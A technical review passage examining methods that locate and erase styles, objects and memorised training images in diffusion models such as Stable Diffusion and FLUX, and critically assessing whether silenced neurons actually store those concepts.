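In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two layers starting at layer 8 controlled style, and two starting at layer 6 controlled objects. In Stable Diffusion XL, which has 70 cross-attention layers, three starting at layer 45 controlled style, and five starting at layer 15 controlled objects. In DeepFloyd, the starting layer depended on the prompt. It was layer 6 for "the British Monarch" and layer 12 for "the President of the United States". Five people compared pictures from before and after the swap and confirmed the change in 92.58% of cases.

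LocoGen and causal tracing can give different results for cross-attention and both be correct. Suppose a style appears only when two layers both receive the painter's name. Restoring one layer, as causal tracing does, will not bring the style back, but changing the prompt in either layer, as LocoGen does, will remove it.

To erase a concept, Basu and colleagues rewrite the key and value matrices in the layers that LocoGen finds. This edit, LocoEdit, needs no training. For each matrix it solves

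$$\min_W\ \lVert X_{\text{orig}}W-X_{\text{target}}\widehat W\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert W-\widehat W\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\widehat W$ is the original matrix, $X_{\text{orig}}$ contains the text vectors for the last token of the painter's name in several prompts, and $X_{\text{target}}$ contains those for the neutral wording. The first term makes "Van Gogh" produce the keys and values of "a painting", and the second limits the change to the matrix. The edit worked poorly in DeepFloyd, whose text encoder spreads information about the name over later tokens as well.

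Basu and colleagues also searched for units within the chosen layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They ranked the key and value outputs by how much they differed between prompts with and without a painter's name. Silencing 50 or 100 of 1,280 units removed styles, but picture quality declined as more units were silenced. A layer can therefore be a useful place to start looking for concept neurons, though its units may also serve other concepts.

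### Attention heads

Park, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, searched the 128 cross-attention heads of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They chose 34 broad categories, such as colour, material and animals, with ten example words for each. To find which category best matched each head, they compared the head's queries with its keys for one word per category, such as "white" for colour, in every round as the model generated 2,100 pictures. The category with the highest average attention gained a point for that head. Each category therefore has 128 scores, one per head, which form its head relevance vector.

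To test the scores, Park and colleagues multiplied the attention maps for the meaningful words in the prompt by −2, in one head after another. A copper object no longer looked like copper after 11 heads when they started with those most relevant to material, but only after 71 when they started with the least relevant. The CLIP similarity between the pictures and the category's words showed the same pattern. In Stable Diffusion XL, which has about 1,300 heads, a sofa disappeared after 211 heads when they started with the most relevant and after 711 when they started with the least relevant.

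This is good evidence that the ranking is meaningful, but multiplying by −2 reverses and doubles a head's contribution, so silencing the same 11 heads might leave some copper behind. The categories are also too broad to show whether any heads are specific to copper. The scores use only the keys, not the values.

The scores can also be used to steer the model. Given the word "lavender", for example, the model may draw the plant when the user means the colour. Strengthening the heads relevant to colour and weakening those relevant to plants helps correct this. In a human evaluation of ten such ambiguous prompts, the misinterpretation rate fell from 63.0% to 15.9%.

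### How newer models combine text and images

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, every cross-attention layer receives the same text vectors in every round. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use transformers that update the text vectors along with the image features. Let $x_\ell$ be the text vectors that enter block $\ell$ and $z_\ell$ the image features. The block computes keys and values for both and joins them:

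$$K_\ell=[W_K^{\text{txt}}x_\ell,\;W_K^{\text{img}}z_\ell],\qquad V_\ell=[W_V^{\text{txt}}x_\ell,\;W_V^{\text{img}}z_\ell].$$

It does the same with the queries, so information flows in both directions between the words and the picture. The text vectors in later blocks therefore depend on the random seed and the current round.

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, describe how FLUX.1 implements this design. The model's first 19 blocks use separate weights for text and image features, which interact only in attention. The next 38 blocks process both together. For a 512 by 512 pixel image, attention covers 1,024 image positions and 512 text token positions.

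Erasure methods such as UCE and ESD commonly target separate cross-attention layers, which FLUX does not have. *EraseAnything++* (2026) reports that adapting such methods to FLUX can leave traces of the concept. A formula like the one in LocoEdit also requires the vector that represents "Van Gogh" at a given layer, and in FLUX that vector keeps changing.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX also condense the prompt into one summary vector, which helps to scale and shift activity throughout the network. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) found in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* that they had to edit this second route as well to suppress a concept effectively.

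The training target has also changed. As *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation* (2026) explains, these models learn to follow a straight path between noise and image. They estimate a velocity, $\epsilon-z_0$, instead of the noise $\epsilon$, so a method whose loss is based on noise estimates needs a new loss.

In tests by Li and colleagues, UCE reached a mean erasure rate of 68.67% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but only 35.08% on Stable Diffusion 3, where the unedited model already scored 31.42%. The architecture does not rule out a successful transfer, though, and much seems to depend on how a method is adapted. When Kumar and colleagues adapted UCE to Stable Diffusion 3.5, a classifier failed to recognise the erased object in 84.5% of pictures. Their version of ConceptPrune left 72.3% of other objects recognisable, unlike the adaptation that nearly destroyed Stable Diffusion 3.

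### Ranking transformer blocks

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, rank whole blocks by how much the words for a concept contribute to the image features. For text token $j$ and image position $i$, the contribution is

$$c_{ij}=\left\lVert\sum_{h=1}^{H}a_{ij}^{h}\,v_j^{h}W_O^{h}\right\rVert_2,$$

where $a_{ij}^{h}$ is the attention weight in head $h$, $v_j^{h}$ is the token's value and $W_O^{h}$ is the head's output matrix. Unlike the head relevance scores, this includes the values. Zarei and colleagues average it over image positions, prompts and seeds.

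They then give the $K$ highest-ranked blocks a neutral prompt, for example with "a character" in place of "the Batman". To check whether Batman has disappeared, they use CLIP and LLaVA, a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures. For painters, they use CSD, a measure of stylistic similarity.

The number of blocks needed varied widely. In PixArt-α, a transformer with 28 blocks, changing four was enough for about 80% of the painters. Picasso's style typically required six to eight blocks and Van Gogh's about 12. In FLUX, changing two of the 57 blocks noticeably reduced the CLIP score for copyrighted characters, while animals depended on more of the network.

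The counts for PixArt-α and FLUX are hard to compare because text reaches their blocks differently. Each PixArt-α block receives the original prompt, so changing the prompt in one block doesn't change it in the others. In FLUX, each block passes its updated text vectors to the next. If one block receives "a character" instead of Batman's name, the next receives an updated version of that neutral text, so changing two blocks may keep the name from many others. Restoring the original text after each changed block would help show whether the edit works through the changed blocks themselves or by keeping the name from later ones.

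Zarei and colleagues checked their ranking in PixArt-α by trying every group of six neighbouring blocks. The best group lowered the CLIP score for style by 0.0232, compared with 0.0194 for the six highest-ranked blocks. The ranking can select any six blocks, including that group, so it missed some of the most influential ones, though it is about 28 times faster than trying every group.

Zarei and colleagues fine-tuned only the five highest-ranked of PixArt-α's 28 blocks to erase each of 30 painters' styles. This removed the styles about as well as training the whole model, did less harm to other content and used about 30% less memory. However, training any five blocks might do less harm than training all 28, so a comparison with five randomly chosen blocks would test the ranking better than a comparison with the whole model.

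Mazur and colleagues trace how features in FLUX influence one another, rather than looking for a set of blocks. They replace the feed-forward layers in the first 16 blocks with transcoders, which are networks that imitate a layer's output using only a few active features. This lets them calculate how much each earlier feature contributes to a later one, including contributions from text to image. The prompt has more influence in early rounds, and image features have more in later ones. Each calculation takes about 40 minutes and explains a single feature at one position in one round. It also leaves out the last 41 blocks, so the method is still far from fully explaining how FLUX generates an image of a cat.

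### LocoEdit in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX

Kumar and colleagues adapted LocoEdit as a comparison for their own erasure method. Because the text vectors are no longer fixed, they replaced LocoGen's prompt swap with a simpler search. They set the key and value projections to zero in three consecutive attention layers at a time, generated images from 100 random COCO captions and measured how much the average CLIP score fell. The most influential layers were 18 to 20 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 1 to 3 in FLUX.

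This search finds the layers where losing attention most damages ordinary pictures. It does not involve the concept to be erased, so it selects the same layers for Van Gogh and for a dog. It also favors early layers, because damage to the text vectors in layer 1 can affect every later layer.

The next table gives the share of pictures in which LLaVA did not recognise the concept. The figures for the unedited models come from LLaVA's accuracy on their pictures.

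| Model and type of concept | Unedited | LocoEdit | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, styles | 37.9% | 41.5% | 61.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, objects | 5.7% | 37.9% | 84.5% |
| FLUX, styles | 68.2% | 66.5% | 67.4% |
| FLUX, objects | 4.7% | 35.8% | 87.5% |

LocoEdit had almost no effect on styles. With LocoEdit, FLUX failed to produce a recognisable style 66.5% of the time, slightly less often than the unedited model. LocoEdit removed some objects, but UCE, which edits the matrices in all the attention layers, removed far more. The three layers that matter most for ordinary captions evidently do not control these objects on their own.

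Kumar and colleagues' own method, BLOCK, replaces the layers that pass text into the generator with transcoders, instead of searching the generator's layers. It then redirects the features for the target to the output for an empty token. On FLUX, LLaVA then failed to detect the erased style in 88.6% of pictures and the erased object in 93.2%. As with SNCE, the result is little evidence of where the generator stores the ability to draw the concept.

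### How CeFlune chooses modules

For CeFlune, Li and colleagues first reduce all the numbers $h$ in a linear module's input or output to a single value. Apart from tiny constants, it is

$$\psi(h)=\frac{N_{\neq0}}{N}\cdot\frac{\sum_n|h_n|}{\lVert h\rVert_2},$$

where $N$ is how many numbers there are and $N_{\neq0}$ is how many of them are not zero. The module's response is $\psi$ of its output minus $\psi$ of its input.

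This measures how evenly activity is spread, not how strong it is. The list (1, 1, 1, 1) has a value of 2, while (2, 0, 0, 0) has a value of 0.25. Doubling every number in either list leaves its value the same.

Li and colleagues record the response in every round of generation, once with a prompt such as "parachute" and once with empty text. They average each series over 60 random seeds and calculate the Spearman correlation between the two, which is high if the responses rise and fall in the same order. CeFlune selects a module if the correlation is not statistically significant ($p \geq 0.05$). With 50 rounds, this corresponds to a correlation between about −0.28 and 0.28.

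A lack of correlation is weak evidence that a module responds to the concept. Suppose a module's responses to empty text and to "parachute" both stay constant except for small, independent random changes. The two series would be uncorrelated, so CeFlune would select the module. Another module might respond much more to "parachute" than to empty text, by the same amount in every round. Its two series would be perfectly correlated, so CeFlune would reject it.

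The statistical test also has problems. It treats the rounds as independent, although each one starts from the result of the last. Its cut-off depends on the number of rounds. With 20 rounds, a correlation of 0.4 would not count as significant. And CeFlune considers modules with a strong negative correlation, which means that the concept reverses the usual pattern, only if it has found fewer than two others.

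A simple check would be to compare two sets of runs that both use empty text but different seeds. If a module's responses do not correlate between these sets either, the lack of correlation is not due to the parachute concept. The selection may also pick up modules that respond to prompts in general. Li and colleagues applied it to 40 concepts and found that, for some pairs of concepts from different categories, the modules selected for both made up 0.71 of all the modules selected for either. Two sets of six modules would have this overlap if they shared five.

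### Random modules and other edits

Li and colleagues tested CeFlune's selection of modules by fine-tuning random modules with the same loss. They also tried other edits on the modules CeFlune had selected. The table gives averages over six concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with CLIP scores for everyday captions.

| Edit | Erasure rate | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.17% | 25.75 |
| Fine-tune the selected modules | 96.83% | 24.57 |
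| Fine-tune an equal number of random modules | 67.11% | 25.09 |
| Fine-tune random modules of similar total size | 74.47% | 25.16 |
| Set the selected modules' weights to zero | 87.50% | 21.47 |
| Replace the selected modules' outputs with those for empty text | 83.33% | 17.45 |

The choice of modules clearly matters, since training the selected ones raises the erasure rate by 22 percentage points even compared with training random modules of similar total size. But training the random modules still achieves 73% of CeFlune's improvement over the unedited model, so training modules with no special connection to a concept can also make it disappear.

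The selected modules may also be easier to train for erasing any concept. A more specific control would be to erase the parachute by training the modules selected for the tench. If that worked equally well, the selection would have found modules that are easy to edit for any concept rather than the location of the parachute.

Zeroing the selected modules removed the concepts less often than fine-tuning did and damaged ordinary pictures much more. Replacing the modules' outputs with those for empty text did even more damage, which suggests that the modules also contribute to pictures of other things. Some of the damage may have come from mixing the activity of two different pictures. Li and colleagues do not report the effect of zeroing random modules, so it is unclear how much of the 87.50% depends on which modules were selected.

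The training loss matters about as much as the choice of modules. One of its four terms pushes the model's estimate away from the concept's direction. Without that term, training the selected modules gave an erasure rate of 71.58%, close to the results for random modules. The rate was still 93.25% without another term, which brings the selected modules' responses closer to those for empty text. Most of the erasure therefore does not depend on correcting the responses that CeFlune used to find the modules.

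Damage also varied by concept. After CeFlune erased the parachute from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the CLIP score on everyday captions fell to 19.58, but it stayed above 25 for each of the other five concepts. The average of 24.57 obscures this difference.

Li and colleagues applied CeFlune to five models. The mean erasure rate was 96.8% on both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion 3, 93.2% on FLUX, 76.8% on Stable Diffusion 2 and 74.6% on Stable Diffusion XL. The two models with the lowest rates use a U-Net, so the change to transformers does not explain CeFlune's lower erasure rates.

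## Whether silenced neurons stored the concept

Li and colleagues could often erase a concept by training randomly chosen modules, so successful erasure alone doesn't show where the model had stored the concept. An edit could support any of four claims about the changed neurons, and each claim needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The neurons control the concept | Change them and see whether the concept appears or disappears, then check that changing as many random neurons in the same layers has no such effect |
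| The concept needs the neurons | Silence them, then try to produce the concept by other routes, such as synonyms, descriptions and text vectors that match no written prompt |
| The neurons serve only this concept | Silence them and test close relatives, unrelated concepts and everyday prompts |
| The neurons store the concept | Take content that the model demonstrably learned in training, change only these neurons, and check that no input brings the content back while the rest of the model still works |

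For a test of storage to be fair, the edit also must not add information about the content. A more direct test would be to train a copy of a model on one new picture, then move only the selected weights from the copy back into the original. If the original can then generate the picture, those weights store what the training added.

Silencing neurons that store a concept doesn't always stop the model from drawing it, because other weights can hold the same information. If two sets of weights each contain enough information to draw a certain picture, the model can still draw it when only one set is silenced.

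Kim and No (2026) show in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* that something can also control a picture without storing it. They collected 458 prompts for which Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces a training picture almost exactly. The padding in a prompt consists of repeated end-of-text tokens. When Kim and No blanked out the vectors for the prompt's words, the pictures stayed fairly similar to the originals. When they blanked out the end-of-text vector and padded with exclamation marks instead, the copying largely stopped, although they had not changed the U-Net. The end-of-text and padding vectors therefore control the copying, but they can hardly store the picture, because the text encoder computes them from the caption alone and CompVis kept that encoder fixed while training the U-Net.

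### Why Cones doesn't show storage

Liu and colleagues say they want to understand how a diffusion model "memorizes subjects in its parameter space". But their subjects are particular objects, such as one cat, shown to the model only in a few photographs. The model had probably never stored these objects. This isn't certain, because the photographs came from e-commerce sites and the photo site Unsplash, and the model's training pictures also came from the web. But even if one of the photographs was among them, the original training would not have linked it to V*.

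Silencing the selected weights makes the cat appear. This is also evidence that they did not store it, because silencing weights that stored the cat should have made it disappear.

The obvious source of the likeness is the trained mask, since a list of zeros and ones can hold a lot of information. If a mask silences a share $p$ of $N$ candidate weights, the number of bits it can hold is

$$\log_2\binom{N}{pN}\approx N\left[-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\right].$$

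With the 19 million weights that Custom Diffusion trains and the 1.32% that Cones silences, the mask can hold at most about 1.9 million bits, or 240 kilobytes. That is nearly 50 times the 5 kilobytes Cones 2 uses to store a subject's likeness, but the mask may use only a small part of this capacity.

Earlier research on other networks shows how much a mask can achieve without any help from stored knowledge. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, took image classifiers with random weights and never changed a weight. They trained only a score for each weight and silenced the weights with the lowest scores. Leaving out refinements such as momentum, and writing $\theta$ for the weight, $g$ for its gradient and $\alpha$ for the learning rate, each training step changes the score $s$ as follows:

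$$s\leftarrow s-\alpha\,\theta g.$$

Cones adds up this same product of weight and gradient. In both methods, a weight with a high total of $\theta g$ is a candidate for silencing. The main difference is that Ramanujan and colleagues apply the current mask at every step, so later scores depend on which weights have been silenced.

Their best mask kept 30% of the weights in a large network, Wide ResNet-50, and classified 73.3% of ImageNet test pictures correctly. An ordinary trained network, ResNet-34, reached the same accuracy with slightly more weights than the mask kept. In that experiment, all the weights in a layer had the same size and a random sign. They could not have contained anything about dogs or teapots, so everything the classifier learned from the training pictures was in the mask.

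Ramanujan and colleagues explain this by the enormous number of possible masks. If each of $S$ masks has a tiny chance $q$ of working well, and these chances are independent, the probability that none of them works is $(1-q)^S$, which approaches zero as $S$ grows. Cones has about $2^{1{,}900{,}000}$ masks of the usual size to choose from, so the same reasoning suggests that some mask for Stable Diffusion will produce a good likeness of almost any cat.

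The result extends beyond image classifiers. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) built the layers of a translation system by applying different masks to a single random weight matrix. With pretrained word vectors, the system reached 98% of the translation score of a small trained transformer.

Cones starts from a trained network, however, so *Piggyback* by Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik (2018) is a closer comparison. They took a network that could already classify ImageNet pictures and trained a mask and a new output layer for each new task. The error rate for recognising 196 types of car was 11.87%, slightly better than the 12.49% from fine-tuning the whole network. Training only the new output layer gave 54.66%, so most of the improvement came from the mask. That mask silenced 17% of the weights, far more than Cones silences for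 one subject. But a mask for flowers reduced the error from 20.01% to 7.19% by silencing only 4.5%, less than Cones silences for four subjects.

### What the mask may still reveal

A defender of Cones could reply that the mask works only because the model has already learned a great deal about cats, and that the mask may therefore show how this knowledge is arranged. Results from Mallya and colleagues give some support for this, because the masks they trained for the car task clearly relied on what a different network, ResNet-50, had already learned. The error was 10.38% when the network had been trained on ImageNet and 77.79% when its weights were random.

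The masks for birds and flowers silenced weights mostly outside the early layers, while the mask for recognising painters silenced weights in the early layers too. This makes sense if early layers detect simple patterns that most photographs share, and paintings differ from photographs even in those patterns.

Cones masks might likewise show which weights the model uses to distinguish one cat from another. To test this, researchers could compare masks for two similar cats, for a cat and a dog, and for a cat and a pot. If the masks reflect the model's knowledge, their overlap should decrease in that order, and masks from two searches for the same cat should overlap most. This result would be some evidence of where the model keeps its general knowledge of cats, but it would not mean that the model had stored this particular cat.

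The selected weights appear to control the subject, but this exact mask isn't necessary for drawing it, since DreamBooth can draw the same cat without silencing anything. There is little evidence that the weights affect only one subject.

### Finding the units behind a memorised image

Memorised images offer a better test of storage because researchers have the training picture and its caption, so they know exactly what the model learned and can measure how closely an output matches the picture. The usual measure is SSCD, which compares two pictures as a CLIP score does but uses a network built to detect copies. Researchers often count a score above 0.7 as a copy.

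NeMo, the method that Hintersdorf and colleagues developed, searches for units behind a memorised image in the value layers of cross-attention. It covers only the first half of the U-Net and its middle block, because blocking value layers in the second half had little effect on copying. The search has four steps:

1. Run a single denoising round from ten random seeds and compare the changes that the model makes to the noise. With a memorised caption, these changes are very similar whatever the seed.
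2. Measure how unusual each unit's activity is for this caption. If $a$ is the unit's average absolute output across the tokens, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $a$ for ordinary captions, the measure is $z=(a-\mu)/\sigma$.
3. Silence every unit for which $z$ is above 5 or below −5. If the changes from different seeds are still too similar, lower this threshold by 0.25, add the most active units in each layer, and try again.
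4. Switch the silenced units back on, first one layer at a time and then one unit at a time. Keep only those that the model needs to have silenced to prevent the copying.

For images that the model copied exactly, the median number of selected units was four. Without the last selection step, it would have been 26.5. Silencing the selected units reduced the median similarity to the training picture from 0.83 to 0.09. When Hintersdorf and colleagues instead silenced the same number of random units in the same layers, the median similarity was still 0.80. This is strong evidence that the selected units control copying triggered by the caption.

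The units affect more than one image, though. Two units in the first value layer accounted for 17% of the exactly copied images. One was associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers. The quality of everyday pictures hardly changed even when the researchers silenced 750 units, but such a general measure could miss damage to podcast covers.

For each of 28 captions, NeMo found only one unit. Such a unit probably passes on a signal from the caption, and other parts of the network then produce the picture. It has 768 weights, too few to easily store a whole picture, whose latent contains 16,384 numbers. This comparison doesn't rule out storage, because pictures can be compressed and the model can use what it learned from similar ones. Hintersdorf and colleagues also propose that the units trigger the copying, while other parts of the U-Net, such as its convolutional layers,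 carry it out. Yet they describe single neurons as responsible for memorising particular training images, which readers could easily take to mean that the neurons store them.

### A shared set of weights for many images

In *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located*, Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) make the broader claim that memorisation as a whole is located in a compact set of weights, which they call a subspace. They look for individual weights in the second feed-forward matrix of Stable Diffusion 1.5 by comparing memorised captions with empty text, using the same Wanda score as ConceptPrune.

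Researchers drew ten sets of ten captions from a collection of 500 and made a mask from each set. Each mask covered about 1% of the feed-forward weights, and the masks overlapped strongly. When the researchers pruned the model with a mask from ten captions, it also copied fewer of the images belonging to the other 490 captions.

This is good evidence that the weights control copying in general, but it makes them less likely to store individual images. A mask made from ten captions contains no information about the other 490 images. The weights it silences could help the model follow any caption very closely, and exact copying may depend on that.

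The overlap may also come from the comparison with empty text, which can't separate weights that respond to memorised captions from weights that respond to any caption. Masks made from ordinary captions would show how much of the overlap is due to memorisation.

Chavhan and colleagues also tested whether someone could still extract memorised images from a pruned model. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on a collection in which 100 pictures appeared 50 times each. An extraction test identified eight of these pictures as memorised before pruning and none after. The test relied on prompts, so it could not show whether the images were still accessible by other means. The versions of the model from before and after this fine-tuning would also suit the test of moving selected weights from one to the other.

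### Recovering images after silencing

In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) tested whether silencing removes the images from the model or only stops their captions from producing them. All five NeMo authors took part in this retest of their method. The team silenced units with NeMo or pruned weights with Wanda, then searched for other text embeddings that would make the model produce the image again. A text embedding is the full list of vectors that the U-Net normally receives from the text encoder, but the search could use embeddings that didn't correspond to any written prompt.

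The next table shows the share of images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 could still reproduce. An image counts as reproduced if at least one of ten generated pictures has a similarity to it above 0.7.

| Model and images | From the caption | Through other text embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, memorised images | 98% | – |
| After NeMo, memorised images | 20% | 99% |
| After Wanda pruning, memorised images | 0% | 72% |
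| Unedited model, non-memorised images | 0% | 0% |

The non-memorised images are an essential control because a search guided by the training picture could in principle write the picture into the text embedding, just as training writes a cat into the Cones mask. The embedding contains 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers, more than three times as many as a picture's latent, and Kowalczuk and colleagues could reproduce arbitrary pictures with about ten times as much searching. In the main test, the similarity for non-memorised images rose from 0.17 to 0.48, so the embeddings did carry some information. But they did not carry enough to produce copies, and a separate check of the same control found a recovery rate of only 2%. Most of the information about the memorised images must therefore have survived in the edited models.

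After NeMo, then, the model needed the silenced units to generate the images only when it was given the original caption. The result for Wanda is less clear, because the 28% of images that were not recovered may have been gone, or the search may have been too short. Pruning 10% of the weights instead of 1% prevented recovery but badly damaged the model. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, other embeddings recovered 100% of the images after NeMo and 53% after Wanda.

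### Whether memorisation is spread through the model

Kowalczuk and colleagues go further and argue that memorisation is not local. For one image, they began the search from 100 random embeddings, and all 100 searches succeeded. The resulting embeddings were far apart, and the activity they produced inside the U-Net differed about as much as it does between captions of different memorised images.

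The researchers then applied NeMo and Wanda to these embeddings. Different triggers for the same image led the methods to select different weights. The overlap between selections, measured as a share of their union, averaged below 0.6 in most layers for Wanda. For NeMo, it averaged about 0.6 in the first layer and more than 0.8 in the others. NeMo's high average is partly an artefact, because it usually selected nothing in three of the seven layers and the measure counts two empty selections as a perfect match.

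An overlap somewhat below 0.6 would still be far above chance, since two random sets that each cover 1% of the weights would have an overlap of only 0.005. Wanda evidently selects many of the same weights for different triggers. But selections for different images overlapped about as much as selections for the same image, so the shared weights are not specific to one image. This fits the shared subspace that Chavhan and colleagues describe, but not the idea that each image has its own neurons.

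None of this proves that the information is spread through the whole network. NeMo and Wanda search only particular layers, so the images might be stored in a compact set of weights elsewhere. The activity measurements cover only the first denoising step, when the latent is still pure noise. Processes that look different at that stage might become similar later, as the image forms.

As further evidence, Kowalczuk and colleagues removed the images by fine-tuning the whole U-Net. They trained it to produce pictures that resembled the originals without copying them when given many triggers. They also mixed in ordinary captioned pictures to preserve its other abilities. Other text embeddings could then recover only 2% of the images, and the FID on everyday pictures improved slightly, from 14.44 to 13.61.

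The success of this training doesn't show that removal requires changes throughout the model. ESD also retrains much of the U-Net, but 98% of the images could still be recovered afterward. The decisive difference may be that the new training used many triggers per image. Applying the same training to only a few layers would separate the two explanations. The researchers tried LoRA, which restricts each matrix to a simpler kind of change, and it failed to remove the images. That result doesn't separate the explanations, because LoRA doesn't limit which parts of the network the training can reach.

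### The case for a few attention heads

*Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, from November 2026, reaches a more local conclusion. It scores each cross-attention head by how much the prompt changes its attention map. If $A^c$ is the map with the prompt and $A^u$ the map with empty text, the score is

$$S=1-\frac{\langle A^c,A^u\rangle}{\lVert A^c\rVert\,\lVert A^u\rVert}.$$

For memorised captions, a few heads in the first four layers had unusually high scores. Silencing the top three heads in each of these layers greatly reduced copying, while silencing the bottom three had almost no effect. Silencing three random heads per layer reduced copying moderately.

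The paper's method is gentler than silencing because it subtracts only the part of a head's output that lies along the difference made by the prompt. Applied to the first four layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4, it reduced the average similarity to the training pictures from 0.512 to 0.158, while the CLIP score fell from 0.301 to 0.259. Changing the other twelve layers instead reduced the similarity to 0.218, but the CLIP score fell to 0.193. The early layers are therefore the better place to intervene, though the later ones also contribute to the copying.

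The selected heads contain 61.40% of the units that NeMo finds, and 77.14% of those in the first four layers. Each layer in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has eight heads, so choosing three at random would cover an average of 37.5% of the units if they were evenly distributed. The agreement in the first four layers is about twice that. Both methods therefore seem to detect the same effect of the caption, although they measure it differently.

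The experiments use only the original captions, not other text embeddings, and the paper does not cite *Finding Dori*. The results of the two studies are compatible, because a caption may act mainly through a few early heads while other embeddings produce the same image in other ways. The paper suggests that the text first determines the subject and layout in the early layers. That explains how the heads control the image, although the title says that memorisation "lives" in them.

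The method also selects the heads anew for each caption in the first round, so it could adapt to a different trigger, which a permanent mask can't do. But another trigger might act through more heads than the method changes. Repeating the test from *Finding Dori* with this method in place would show which is the case.

The evidence comes mostly from older models. In Stable Diffusion 3, only 32 of the 500 captions produced pictures with a similarity above 0.30 to their training images. The method reduced the average similarity for these captions from 0.337 to 0.222, but 0.337 is already far below the usual threshold for a copy.

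### From one image to a concept

Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest adapting NeMo to search for concept neurons, but results for memorised images may not apply to concepts. Kowalczuk and colleagues stress that removing a memorised picture of a car should leave the model able to draw cars, including similar ones, whereas erasing the concept "car" should stop it drawing any car.

Their findings about the methods confirm that erasing a concept and removing a memorised image are different tasks. UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack designed to bring back erased concepts, failed to recover memorised images from the pruned models. ESD was designed to erase concepts, not single pictures, so the 98% recovery rate after ESD doesn't mean that it fails to erase concepts.

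The main lesson about testing does apply to concepts, because ConceptPrune selects weights in much the same way as the pruning in *Finding Dori*, and NeurErase silences value units as NeMo does. Even if a parachute no longer appears when a prompt names it, the model may still contain everything it needs to draw one. There may even be more ways to prompt a concept than a memorised image, because the model learned the concept from many pictures with different captions.

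The recovery rates of 99% and 72% do not carry over to concepts, because recovering a concept is harder to interpret. A close copy of a memorised image is unlikely to arise by chance, whereas a parachute has no single original to compare with, and a search might assemble one from fabric, cords and a person in the air, all of which the model can draw anyway. A suitable control would be a model trained without any pictures of parachutes. If the same search produced parachutes as readily from that model as from the edited one, recovering them would not show that the edited model still stored the concept.
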